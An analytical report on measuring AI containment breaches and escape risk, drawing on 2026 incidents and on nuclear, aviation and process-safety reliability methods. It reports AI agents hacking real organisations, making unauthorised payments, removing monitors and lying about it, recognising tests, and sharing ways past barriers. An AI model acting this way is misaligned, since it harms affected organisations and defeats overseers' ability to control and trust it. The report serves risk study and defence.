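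Unreliable risk estimates are a strong reason not to let a developer release a system just because its own estimate is below the limit. They are a much weaker reason to have no limit, because a limit is the amount of risk people will accept, and they can decide that before anyone knows the actual risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the standard process, in which an organisation sets its criteria at the planning stage and compares the risk with them later. A developer that sets its criteria after seeing its risk estimate can always choose criteria that the estimate meets.

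The other objections mainly concern who publishes the number. If a regulator or an international panel set it, companies would not be claiming the right to choose the limit, and a court could not treat it as a company's private admission. Companies would still have an incentive to produce low estimates, so outsiders would have to check them. A regulator could also use the number only to refuse systems that clearly exceed it, and require capability tests and proven safeguards from all the others.

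## How often do AI systems breach containment, and can a far lower rate be shown?

In 2026 developers disclosed about two dozen incidents in which AI agents did something nobody had authorised, and many of these were containment breaches. The best-documented rate is about one incident in 47,000 test runs. The worked example above, which divided an extinction limit among ten developers, allowed one irreversible escape in a trillion runs. A developer with many breaches could meet that target only if almost none of its breaches could become permanent, which testing alone cannot show.

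### The breaches of 2026

Most of the serious cases happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. To find out what a model can do, testers usually switch off the safeguards that stop customers from using it for hacking, so the test environment has to contain it.

| Who and when | What happened | Runs | Stopped or reversed? |
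|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 entered another organisation's system and read a user's personal information | 1 | Over long before Anthropic found it in August |
| Anthropic, April to July | Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, copied data and deleted records | 4 | Over before Anthropic found it |
| Anthropic, April to July | Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | 1 | The software registry removed the package after about an hour |
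| Anthropic, April to July | An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts | 1 | The model stopped once it recognised that the target was real |
| OpenAI, May to July | Agents got around network controls and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems | hundreds of agents | OpenAI stopped the runs and quarantined the main model |
| OpenAI, June | A model downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website without permission | – | Disclosed in October |
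| OpenAI, 26 June | A model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it | – | OpenAI found it in September |
| Meta, by September | A model hacked a real company during a safety test | – | – |
| Google, by November | A model was involved in a hacking incident during a security test | – | – |
| AISI, by August | Agents with internet access took unauthorised actions online | 10 of 122 | – |

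Most of the details about Claude come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a longer assessment the company published in September. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the largest case, and Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes the two from June.

None of these accounts describes a model that is still running beyond its developer's control. But even after a model is stopped, nobody can make copied data private again, and a company can restore deleted records only if it kept a backup. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions.

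The reported number of incidents varies widely by source. OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 by mid-October. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the company had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by 26 September. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November and alleges at least 80 incidents. No court has tested the claim, and OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. All three figures could be right, because one incident can affect many organisations and a minor one may never be listed on the disclosure page.

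Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. In October three American agencies defined the term "control incident" to cover significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. This is broader than a containment breach, since an agent can switch off a monitor without leaving its environment.

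Broader definitions give much larger numbers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, counted about 340 in the 30 days to 7 August, or 11.3 a day, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The previous peak was 10.5 a day in March, but some of the rise may come from more people looking for incidents.

### Breach rates per run

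To estimate a rate, we need to know how many runs took place as well as how many went wrong. Anthropic and AISI are the only organisations in the table with figures for both. In July Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents:

3 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 0.00002 per run, or about 1 in 47,000.

This estimate rests on a count of only three, so luck could have made it much too high or too low. The table shows how much, using 95 per cent confidence intervals for several ways of counting. If such intervals were calculated from many separate experiments, about 95 per cent of them would contain the true rate.

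| What is counted | Rate | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 3 incidents in 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000 |
| The same incidents, treated as one event | 1 in 141,000 | 1 in 5.6 million to 1 in 25,000 |
| Anthropic: 4 incidents in 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million | 1 in 440 million to 1 in 47 million |
| AISI: 10 of 122 runs | 1 in 12 | 1 in 25 to 1 in 7 |

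The interval in the first row assumes that incidents happen independently, which is doubtful. All three of Anthropic's incidents took place in test environments from Irregular, an Israeli security company, where a configuration error had left the internet connected. OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. This common-cause failure affected four competing developers. In the second row, Anthropic's three incidents therefore count as a single event, which divides the lower end of the interval by about 24.

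Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure, and says the company fixed the problem the same day. If so, breaches from this cause should now be much rarer than the table suggests. But the fix does not address the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to isolate them.

#### Choosing what to count

The third row shows how much the rate depends on which runs are counted. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subordinate agents. The resulting rate is more than 2,500 times lower than the one in the first row, although the models had behaved no better. Most of the added transcripts probably gave the models little opportunity for a serious breach. A developer could lower its published rate in the same way by counting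 more harmless work, so a target per run has to specify which runs qualify.

The number of incidents is also uncertain because searches can miss some. Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained the January case. The larger search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but a search that detects only 47 per cent of incidents would still find all four about 5 per cent of the time.

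Claude also reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and it might overlook the same evidence it had misread during the tests. When Anthropic tried a new type of monitor on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated, so it raised no alarm. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could search on this scale. A company with no reported breaches may therefore have looked less carefully.

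#### Why the rates cannot be pooled

*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that AISI's agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, almost 4,000 times Anthropic's rate per run. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and run it without its cybersecurity safeguards. The test therefore measured how often agents misused access they already had, while Anthropic's review measured how often agents gained access they should not have had and used it to break into real systems.

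Adding the two together gives 13 cases in 141,128 runs, or about 1 in 11,000, which describes neither situation. If AISI had done ten times as many runs with the same proportion of bad outcomes, the combined rate would be eight times higher even though no model had changed. The models also differ. Hindustan Times reports that Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 actions AISI recorded and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out two, so even AISI's own figure mixes systems that may behave very differently.

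### From breaches to escapes

At Anthropic's rate of one breach in 47,000 runs, the ten developers in the earlier examples, each doing 100,000 runs a year, would together have about 21 breaches a year. Keeping irreversible escapes below one in a million years worldwide would require that no more than about one in 21 million of those breaches become irreversible.

The breaches of 2026 provide little evidence about this proportion. In most of Anthropic's cases, nobody had to recall the model, because its run had ended before anyone noticed the breach. The seven runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Claude did not copy itself out in the three incidents disclosed in July, so the intrusion ended with the run, apart from any code or stolen credentials left behind. OpenAI had to stop agents that were still active and succeeded, but one success is weak evidence about whether the next attempt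 would work.

The models also had no apparent reason to stay outside containment. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. A model that wanted to keep running might wait for a good opportunity, and so breach containment less often but be far harder to recall when it did. An estimate that combined today's breach and recall rates would miss this kind of escape.

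### Learning from near misses

Nuclear regulators have a similar problem, because accidents that damage a reactor core are very rare. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore studies near misses, which it calls accident sequence precursors. When a plant reports a fault, such as a broken pump, an analyst works out which barriers were still available and calculates the probability that they would have failed too. If this conditional probability of core damage is at least one in a million, the Commission counts the event as a precursor.

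In its simplest form, the estimate for a group of reactors is

core damage frequency ≈ sum of the conditional probabilities ÷ reactor-years observed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 reactor-years produce 100 minor precursors with a conditional probability of core damage of 1 in 100,000 each, ten with 1 in 1,000, and one with 1 in 20. The sum is 0.001 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.061, so the estimate is one damaged core in about 16,000 reactor-years. If the analyst knew only that no core had been damaged in those 1,000 reactor-years, the frequency could be as high as one in about 330. Near misses therefore allow a much lower estimate, but the single worst event contributes more than 80 per cent of it.

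A near miss can also expose a weakness in time to correct it. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and escaped damage. In 1979 much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operators had not been told the lesson from Davis-Besse. That reactor was at nearly full power, and about half its core melted.

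In a similar case at OpenAI in late May 2026, a team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, which they should not have been able to do. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident in early July did not realise how significant what the team had seen was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

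#### Would the calculation work for AI?

The nuclear calculation requires a model of the accident sequence. Engineers know how a reactor's pumps, valves and power supplies depend on each other and have long records of how often each one fails. No one has a comparable model of what happens between a breach and a permanent escape.

In a hypothetical year with 20 minor breaches and one as serious as the Hugging Face attack, two experts might agree that each minor breach had a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming permanent. If one expert puts the chance for the serious breach at 1 in 1,000, the estimate is one escape in about 1,000 years. If the other puts it at 1 in 100,000, the estimate is one in about 83,000 years. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 80, even though the experts agree about what happened, because their guesses about the serious breach determine nearly the whole result.

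After some near misses, analysts cannot tell which barrier prevented the harm, so they cannot calculate how close it came. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. The company was uncertain why the agent wrote them.

Reporting is also less complete. American reactor operators must report specified faults, while AI developers have largely decided for themselves what to publish. The Next Web notes that Europe already requires reports of serious AI incidents and that OpenAI has asked Congress for a similar rule, but such a rule applies only once a company knows about an incident. Developers can still sort breaches by which barriers remained and investigate the worst ones first, which would show them where to improve their defences even if it gave no reliable escape frequency.

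### How much testing would be enough?

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence, we set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n when n is large.

A hundred trials without a failure show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The same rule applies to operating time measured in system-years, where a system-year is one system operating for one year.

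| Claim | Clean record needed |
|---|---|
| A barrier fails less than once in 1,000 demands | 3,000 trials |
| Fewer than 1 run in 1 million leads to a breach | 3 million runs |
| A system escapes less than once in 1 million years | 3 million system-years |
| Fewer than 1 run in 1 trillion leads to an irreversible escape | 3 trillion runs |

The first two rows are achievable. Anthropic has already searched far more than 3 million transcripts, so a developer with a reliable search could plausibly show a low breach rate for a specific kind of run. The other rows are not achievable. At a million runs a year worldwide, 3 trillion runs would take 3 million years. In the third row, a single failure would increase the required record from 3 million to about 4.7 million system-years.

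Running many copies at once does not solve the problem. A million copies complete 3 million system-years in three years, but if they share a flaw that only a rare situation triggers, they may all pass until that situation arises and then all fail together. If the limit applies to the whole world, it is also a million times stricter for each copy. T years without an escape anywhere show only that escapes happen less than about 3/T times a year, however many systems were running, so five years without one would show a frequency below 0.6 per year. To support a worldwide limit of one in a million per year directly, developers would have to test their systems about 3 million times as much as everyone uses them in a year.

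There is just as little evidence on recall. OpenAI's disclosure page and Anthropic's reports together describe about 23 incidents, none of which is known to have become permanent. Even if all of them were comparable breaches, the exact formula would show only that fewer than 12 per cent become permanent, whereas the example above required fewer than one in 21 million.

#### What engineers found with aircraft software

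Engineers met this limit long before modern AI. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, or about 114,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that no feasible amount of testing could measure a failure rate that low.

Butler and Finelli also considered ways around the problem. One is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but the extrapolation is too uncertain at such low rates. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. This would reduce the testing needed if the versions were known to fail independently. Two versions that each fail once in 1,000 times would then fail together once in a million times, and 3,000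 tests of each would be enough. But different programmers often make mistakes in the same difficult cases. To show that the versions rarely fail together, someone would have to test them together about 3 million times, as many tests as a single program would need to show the same failure rate.

In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a person should believe after watching a system work without failure. If that person had no strong opinion beforehand, and the system has run for time T, the chance that it will run for a further time t is roughly

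T ÷ (T + t).

A system that has run for one year without failure has only about a 50 per cent chance of running for another. For its chance of failure in the next year to be as low as one in a million, it must already have run for about a million years without failure.

Someone who starts out confident needs much less testing to remain confident, but that initial confidence must come from other evidence, such as a careful design process, a mathematical proof about the program or experience with similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence was strong enough to justify claims of one failure in a billion hours. It is weaker still for a large AI model, because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line or can inspect most of it for mistakes.

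### When the safety argument is wrong

Developers who cannot test for a very low escape frequency can try to calculate it from the strength of their barriers. But the calculation may contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg show how to include this possibility. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

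P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A).

A safety report usually gives only P(X, given A), the risk if its argument is correct. When this number is very small, the formula's second term, which covers the case where the argument is wrong, can be much larger than the first.

Suppose a developer calculates an escape frequency of one in a million per year, but the true frequency is one in 1,000 if the argument behind the calculation is flawed. The table shows the overall frequency for different levels of trust in the argument.

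| Chance that the argument is flawed | Overall escape frequency |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1 in 9,900 years |
| 1 per cent | 1 in 91,000 years |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 in 500,000 years |

In the first row, the overall frequency is about 100 times the calculated one. Adding another barrier to the calculation would barely help, because even if the calculated frequency fell to one in a billion, the overall frequency would still be about one in 10,000. The developer would gain much more from finding mistakes, or from a second argument that does not share the assumptions of the first.

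The calculation requires a guess about how likely an escape is if the safety argument is wrong, and people can disagree about that. A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. But anyone who claims an escape frequency of one in a million has to defend both that guess and their estimate of the chance that the argument is wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's examples include Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. Physicists expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but it reacted with fast neutrons and greatly increased the yield. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. Los Alamos designed the bomb and had also produced the 1946 report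 on atmospheric ignition, so even experts there could leave out something important.

#### Mistakes in AI safety arguments

AI safety arguments are much less mature than nuclear physics was in 1954. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 found weak reasoning in several places. METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's tests for misalignment were.

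A later discovery gave some support to this concern. Anthropic dated the report 11 February 2026. In January an early version of the same model had broken into another organisation's systems, but nobody at Anthropic knew until August. The company therefore assessed the risk without an important piece of evidence. This does not refute the report's conclusion, since a later version of the model might behave better and the breach did not become a catastrophe.

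Anthropic also changed its explanation of the three incidents it disclosed in July. It first described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude appeared to believe that the real internet was part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. Anthropic's checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. The chance of error in a developer's safety argument may therefore be higher than 10 per cent.

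### Why AI is harder to test than a valve

The rule of three assumes that the conditions of every trial resemble those of later use, that the system stays the same, and that it fails at random. An AI system can violate all three assumptions.

Developers replace their models every few months. If a developer starts 100,000 runs a year and introduces a new model every four months, each model accumulates about 33,000 runs. If none of those runs fails, the record shows a failure rate below about 1 in 11,000, and the count restarts with the next model. Some evidence carries over if the models are similar, but it is hard to know how much. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. A future model could be worse, and the average of these three would not predict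 its behaviour.

A single run can be a poor guide to how even the same model would behave in another. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. But when the company restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, the model continued the attack in most cases.

#### Behaviour under test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 99.9 per cent of its tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only 1,000 of a million tests then provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour. If it passes all million, the results show that its ordinary failure rate is below about 1 in 330, but a tester who did not know that it recognised tests would claim 1 in 330,000.

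Testers cannot assume that simulated results are either too pessimistic or too optimistic. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so they might be more careful on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had also written that it was in a simulation when it attacked real systems. In later experiments, it carried on when the researchers made the environment look more real, and stopped only when the evidence that it was real was unambiguous.

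#### Failures that are not random

An AI agent may keep trying until it gets past a barrier, whereas a valve does not stick more often because someone wants it open. The test that led to the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that the agents behind most of the activity had used an extremely large amount of reasoning. A breach rate measured on easy tasks would not have predicted how the agents behaved on the unsolved ones.

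One success can also make the next more likely. Agents shared their discoveries on the message board, so others could use a route that one of them had found. Training can have the same effect. Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, as saying that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again. OpenAI reported that attempts to probe the limits of the environment became more common during one of the training runs behind the model.

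AI agents can weaken the barriers meant to contain them. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents working on internal code had removed or suppressed monitoring. In one case, according to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model denied having done so when the user asked. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Multiplying the chance of a breach by the chance that a monitor fails assumes that the two are independent, but with such agents the same behaviour can cause both the breach and the monitor's failure.

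Testers can partly compensate by choosing the worst conditions, such as impossible tasks, ambiguous instructions and far more time than usual. If a model breaches containment in one of 1,000 such tests, it will probably do so less often in ordinary work. Anthropic has added a test with a deliberately misconfigured environment and no permitted solution. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, deep access to its models and systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where it may find failures that the company's own tests have missed.

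## How strong must the barriers be to meet a target?

Suppose AI systems breach containment ten times a year worldwide, and the target is one irreversible escape in 100 million years. The barriers between a breach and an escape may then all fail together only once in a billion breaches. The highest rating in the main international standard for automatic safety systems stops at one failure in 100,000 demands. A developer could still reach one in a billion on paper by multiplying the failure probabilities of several barriers, but the result would be badly wrong if the barriers depended on each other.

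### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical engineers developed layer of protection analysis in the 1990s to check whether a plant has enough barriers. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence at a time, such as a stuck gauge and an overflowing tank, and follows these steps:

1. Set a tolerable frequency for the consequence.
2. Estimate how often the cause occurs.
3. List the barriers that could stop the accident, and estimate how often each one fails on demand.
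4. Multiply the frequency of the cause by these probabilities, and compare the result with the tolerable frequency.
5. If the result is too high, strengthen a barrier or add another.

A barrier counts only if it can stop the accident by itself, it works independently of the cause and the other barriers, and someone can check that it works. An alarm can't stop an accident by itself, so the alarm, the operator who hears it and the valve the operator closes count as one barrier.

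In the petrol tank example, the gauge sticks once in ten years, and the alarm and its operator fail one time in ten. The automatic valve therefore has to act once in 100 years. If the tolerable frequency of an overflow is 1 in 50,000 per year, the valve's probability of failure may be at most

0.00002 ÷ 0.01 = 0.002,

or one in 500. The valve in the original example failed one time in 100, so the company would need a better one.

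### Safety integrity levels

The standard, IEC 61508, sorts automatic safety functions into four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Fails on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The petrol tank needs a level 2 function that fails at most once in 500 demands. Level 2 alone is not enough, because some level 2 functions fail nearly once in 100. The level applies to the whole function, from the sensor to the valve, and is based only on dangerous failures. A valve that closes when it should have stayed open is a nuisance, but it isn't counted because it doesn't cause an overflow.

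The standard also sets requirements for how engineers specify, design and test a system, because a mistake in the specification is present from the first day rather than developing at random, as wear does. If even level 4 is not enough, the company has to add a different kind of protection, such as a relief valve, or change the plant.

### From ten breaches to one escape

The escape target of one in 100 million per year follows from Hong Kong's cut-off of one in a billion and a one-in-ten chance that an escape kills everyone. Anthropic's measured rate implied about 21 breaches a year across ten developers, and ten keeps the arithmetic simple. The barriers may then fail together with a probability of at most

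10⁻⁸ ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁹.

Two independent level 4 barriers could achieve this if one failed once in 10,000 demands and the other once in 100,000. But the levels in the table apply to functions that a plant needs no more than once a year. For functions needed more often, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and the lowest rate in level 4 is one per billion hours. One escape in 100 million years is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹² per hour, which is nearly 900 times lower.

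Suppose a developer has these four safeguards, with invented failure probabilities:

| Safeguard | Fails |
|---|---|
| Monitoring notices the breach in time | 1 in 100 |
| A stop command ends the run | 1 in 1,000 |
| Network controls keep the model's weights inside | 1 in 100 |
| Outside searchers find and remove every copy | 1 in 10 |

Multiplying all four gives one in 100 million, or one escape in 10 million years at ten breaches a year. That is only ten times the target. But a stop command is useless if nobody notices the breach, so monitoring and stopping form a single barrier that fails if either part fails. Its failure probability is 1 − (0.99 × 0.999), or about 0.011. The correct product is

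0.011 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000011,

and the world can expect an escape about every 9,100 years, 1,100 times as often as the developer calculated. A perfect stop command would barely change this, because monitoring would still miss one breach in 100.

### Barriers that fail together

Barriers that really are separate can still share a cause of failure. Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. If each of n barriers fails with probability p, and a fraction β of those failures comes from a cause that disables all of them, then

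P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The βp term covers the shared cause, and the rest covers separate failures that happen to coincide. Three independent barriers that each fail once in 100 demands all fail together once in a million. If a tenth of the failures share a cause, the probability is

0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001,

which is a thousand times higher. Extra barriers then add almost nothing:

| Failures with a shared cause | Two barriers | Three barriers | Five barriers |
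|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

To reach one in a billion with five such barriers, a developer would have to ensure that no more than about one failure in 11 million had a shared cause. For duplicated industrial equipment, the scoring method in IEC 61508 puts this share, β, between about 0.5 and 10 per cent. The model is crude, since a real cause may disable two barriers and leave a third working. Even so, once shared causes account for most failures of all the barriers together, a developer gains more by removing those causes than by adding barriers.

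AI systems can create such causes themselves, because one group of agents can weaken a barrier for another. Axios reports that one of OpenAI's internal models found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

Defences may also come to share weaknesses with the systems they guard against. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. This may be the only way to keep up with attacks at machine speed. But if the defending and attacking models come from the same family, they may overlook the same flaws or respond to the same misleading text. A barrier that uses no AI, such as a missing network cable, doesn't have these weaknesses.

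#### A 12.8 per cent chance of losing control

A quantitative risk analysis from June 2026 shows how assumed independence can produce a falsely precise result. It used a bowtie diagram, which places the causes of an accident on the left, the accident in the middle and its consequences on the right. The accident was human loss of control over advanced AI by 2070. Each of six threats had two or three barriers against it, and the analysis multiplied the probability of the threat by the probability that each barrier fails. For an AI that subverts its off switch, the central estimates were

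0.14 × 0.65 × 0.6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.022.

The six threats together give about 12 per cent. A simulation that varied all the inputs produced a median of 12.8 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 11.3 to 14.4 per cent.

This interval is much narrower than the disagreement among experts, because each of the 1,000 simulation rounds drew every input separately. A pessimistic value for one barrier usually coincided with an optimistic value for another, and the errors cancelled out. But someone who overrates one barrier against a capable AI will probably overrate the rest too. The same formula gives about 4 per cent if every input takes its most optimistic value, and about 30 per cent if every input takes its most pessimistic value.

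The analysis also assumed that the barriers fail independently. At the opposite extreme, the barriers against a threat fail together as often as their individual probabilities allow, so only the most reliable one matters. The central estimates then give about 38 per cent, three times the published result. The analysis acknowledges that correlated failures could make its figure too low, but it wrongly describes the narrow interval as a sign of robustness.

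Its inputs are weak as well. The 60 per cent failure rate for containment rests partly on role-playing games in which one person, playing an AI, tried to talk another into letting it out. Even if the estimates are right, these barriers are very poor by industrial standards. Each preventive barrier fails 40 to 65 per cent of the time in the central estimates, so none reaches level 1.

### How much reliability can a developer claim?

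Nuclear regulators limit how much reliability an operator may claim for a single system, whatever the operator calculates. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation advises operators to claim a common-cause failure rate generally no lower than one in 100,000 demands, which it considers the lowest rate that current data and methods can support for a simple system. For a complex or novel system, it may expect a figure of one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. An international standard for nuclear instruments suggests a limit of about one in 10,000 for any single system that contains software, even if its developers followed the strictest procedures.

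These limits stop an operator from claiming a very low failure probability by installing more copies of the same equipment. To go below the limit, the operator must add a system that works differently. The Sizewell B reactor, for example, has a computer-based protection system and a separate one that uses magnetic logic instead of software.

Barriers against AI escape are complex and novel, so it would be generous to assume that one fails only once in 10,000 demands. At ten breaches a year, that gives one escape in 1,000 years, which is 100,000 times the target frequency. If the developer adds a different, equally reliable system, and 1 per cent of failures share a cause, the two fail together about once in a million demands. The escape frequency then falls to one in 100,000 years, still 1,000 times too high.

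A developer that claims one in a billion has to rule out every shared cause of failure that occurs more often than that, including ones nobody has thought of. This is why the limit applies even to a developer with excellent evidence, though it is a judgement and could be too strict in a particular case.

### The Norwegian method

Norway regulates offshore oil and gas platforms without multiplying failure probabilities along a long chain of barriers. The regulator chooses a frequency, and engineers work out how strong the structure must be. The main safety functions must survive any accidental or natural load with a yearly probability of at least 1 in 10,000. For example, the platform must stay standing until everyone has left, and people in each area must have a usable escape route.

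For a wall that protects the living quarters from a gas explosion, engineers simulate many leaks and ignitions, and calculate how often the pressure on the wall exceeds each value. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Pressure on the wall | How often an explosion exceeds it |
|---|---|
| 0.2 bar | 1 in 500 years |
| 0.5 bar | 1 in 2,000 years |
| 1.2 bar | 1 in 10,000 years |
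| 3 bar | 1 in 100,000 years |

The engineers look up the explosion pressure for 1 in 10,000 years in the table, which is 1.2 bar, and build a wall that withstands it. A stronger explosion might destroy the wall, but one is expected less than once in 10,000 years. The engineers don't have to observe the wall for that long to check that it is strong enough, because they can calculate its strength or test a section at 1.2 bar. The uncertainty is mostly in the table, which they build from records of leaks and ignitions on many platforms.

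#### What is the load for AI?

The closest equivalent to explosion pressure is the effort and skill that AI systems direct against a barrier. One possible unit is the number of hours a human expert would need to mount the same attack, added up over all the agents. A developer would estimate how often attacks exceed each size, choose the size that is exceeded only as often as its target allows, and have human and AI testers attack the barrier with at least that much effort.

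The frequency of such attacks depends on both a model's ability and its inclination, since a model that could mount a huge attack may almost never try. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three methods relevant to inclination: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. None of them yet provides a curve like the one for explosions. The largest known attack, by hundreds of agents on Hugging Face, is a single event, so we cannot estimate from it alone how often attacks ten times larger will happen.

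A model can also search for the weakest point in a barrier, which an explosion cannot do. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the agents in the Hugging Face case reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in an internal software server. Before anyone knew about the flaw, the barrier would have looked much stronger than it was. A barrier that survived 1,000 hours of expert attack might therefore fail within an hour against a model that finds a flaw the experts missed. This means a strength test cannot guarantee the strength it measures, although it can reveal weaknesses.

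#### When the load grows

Most offshore loads change slowly, though there are exceptions. As companies extracted oil and gas from Norway's Ekofisk field, the seabed sank by several metres, and high waves came closer to the platform decks. In 1987 the operator jacked up several platforms by six metres.

For AI, the load could grow within months. Suppose a barrier withstands every attack except those that happen less than once in 10,000 years, and the size of attacks then doubles every four months. The result depends on how rare large attacks were at the start:

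| Time since design | Size of attacks | Barrier exceeded, if attacks ten times larger are 10 times rarer | Barrier exceeded, if they are 100 times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years |
| 1 year | 8 | 1 in 1,250 years | 1 in 156 years |
| 2 years | 64 | 1 in 156 years | 1 in 2.4 years |

When large attacks are very rare, a slightly stronger barrier makes failure much less likely. But the chance of failure also rises steeply as attacks grow, so the barrier becomes inadequate sooner than it would if large attacks were more common.

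A developer can build a barrier for the load it expects at the end of the barrier's life. In this example, a barrier that has to last two years would need to withstand 64 times the present load. Alternatively, the developer can state the load the barrier was tested against, and stop using the barrier when a new model could exceed that load. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, though without a measured load. When it judged that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and kept a significant number of jobs paused until it could move them to more secure environments.

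### Is recall fast enough?

Recall is a barrier too, but it works only if it finishes before the system is out of reach:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time until nobody can recall the system.

#### Noticing

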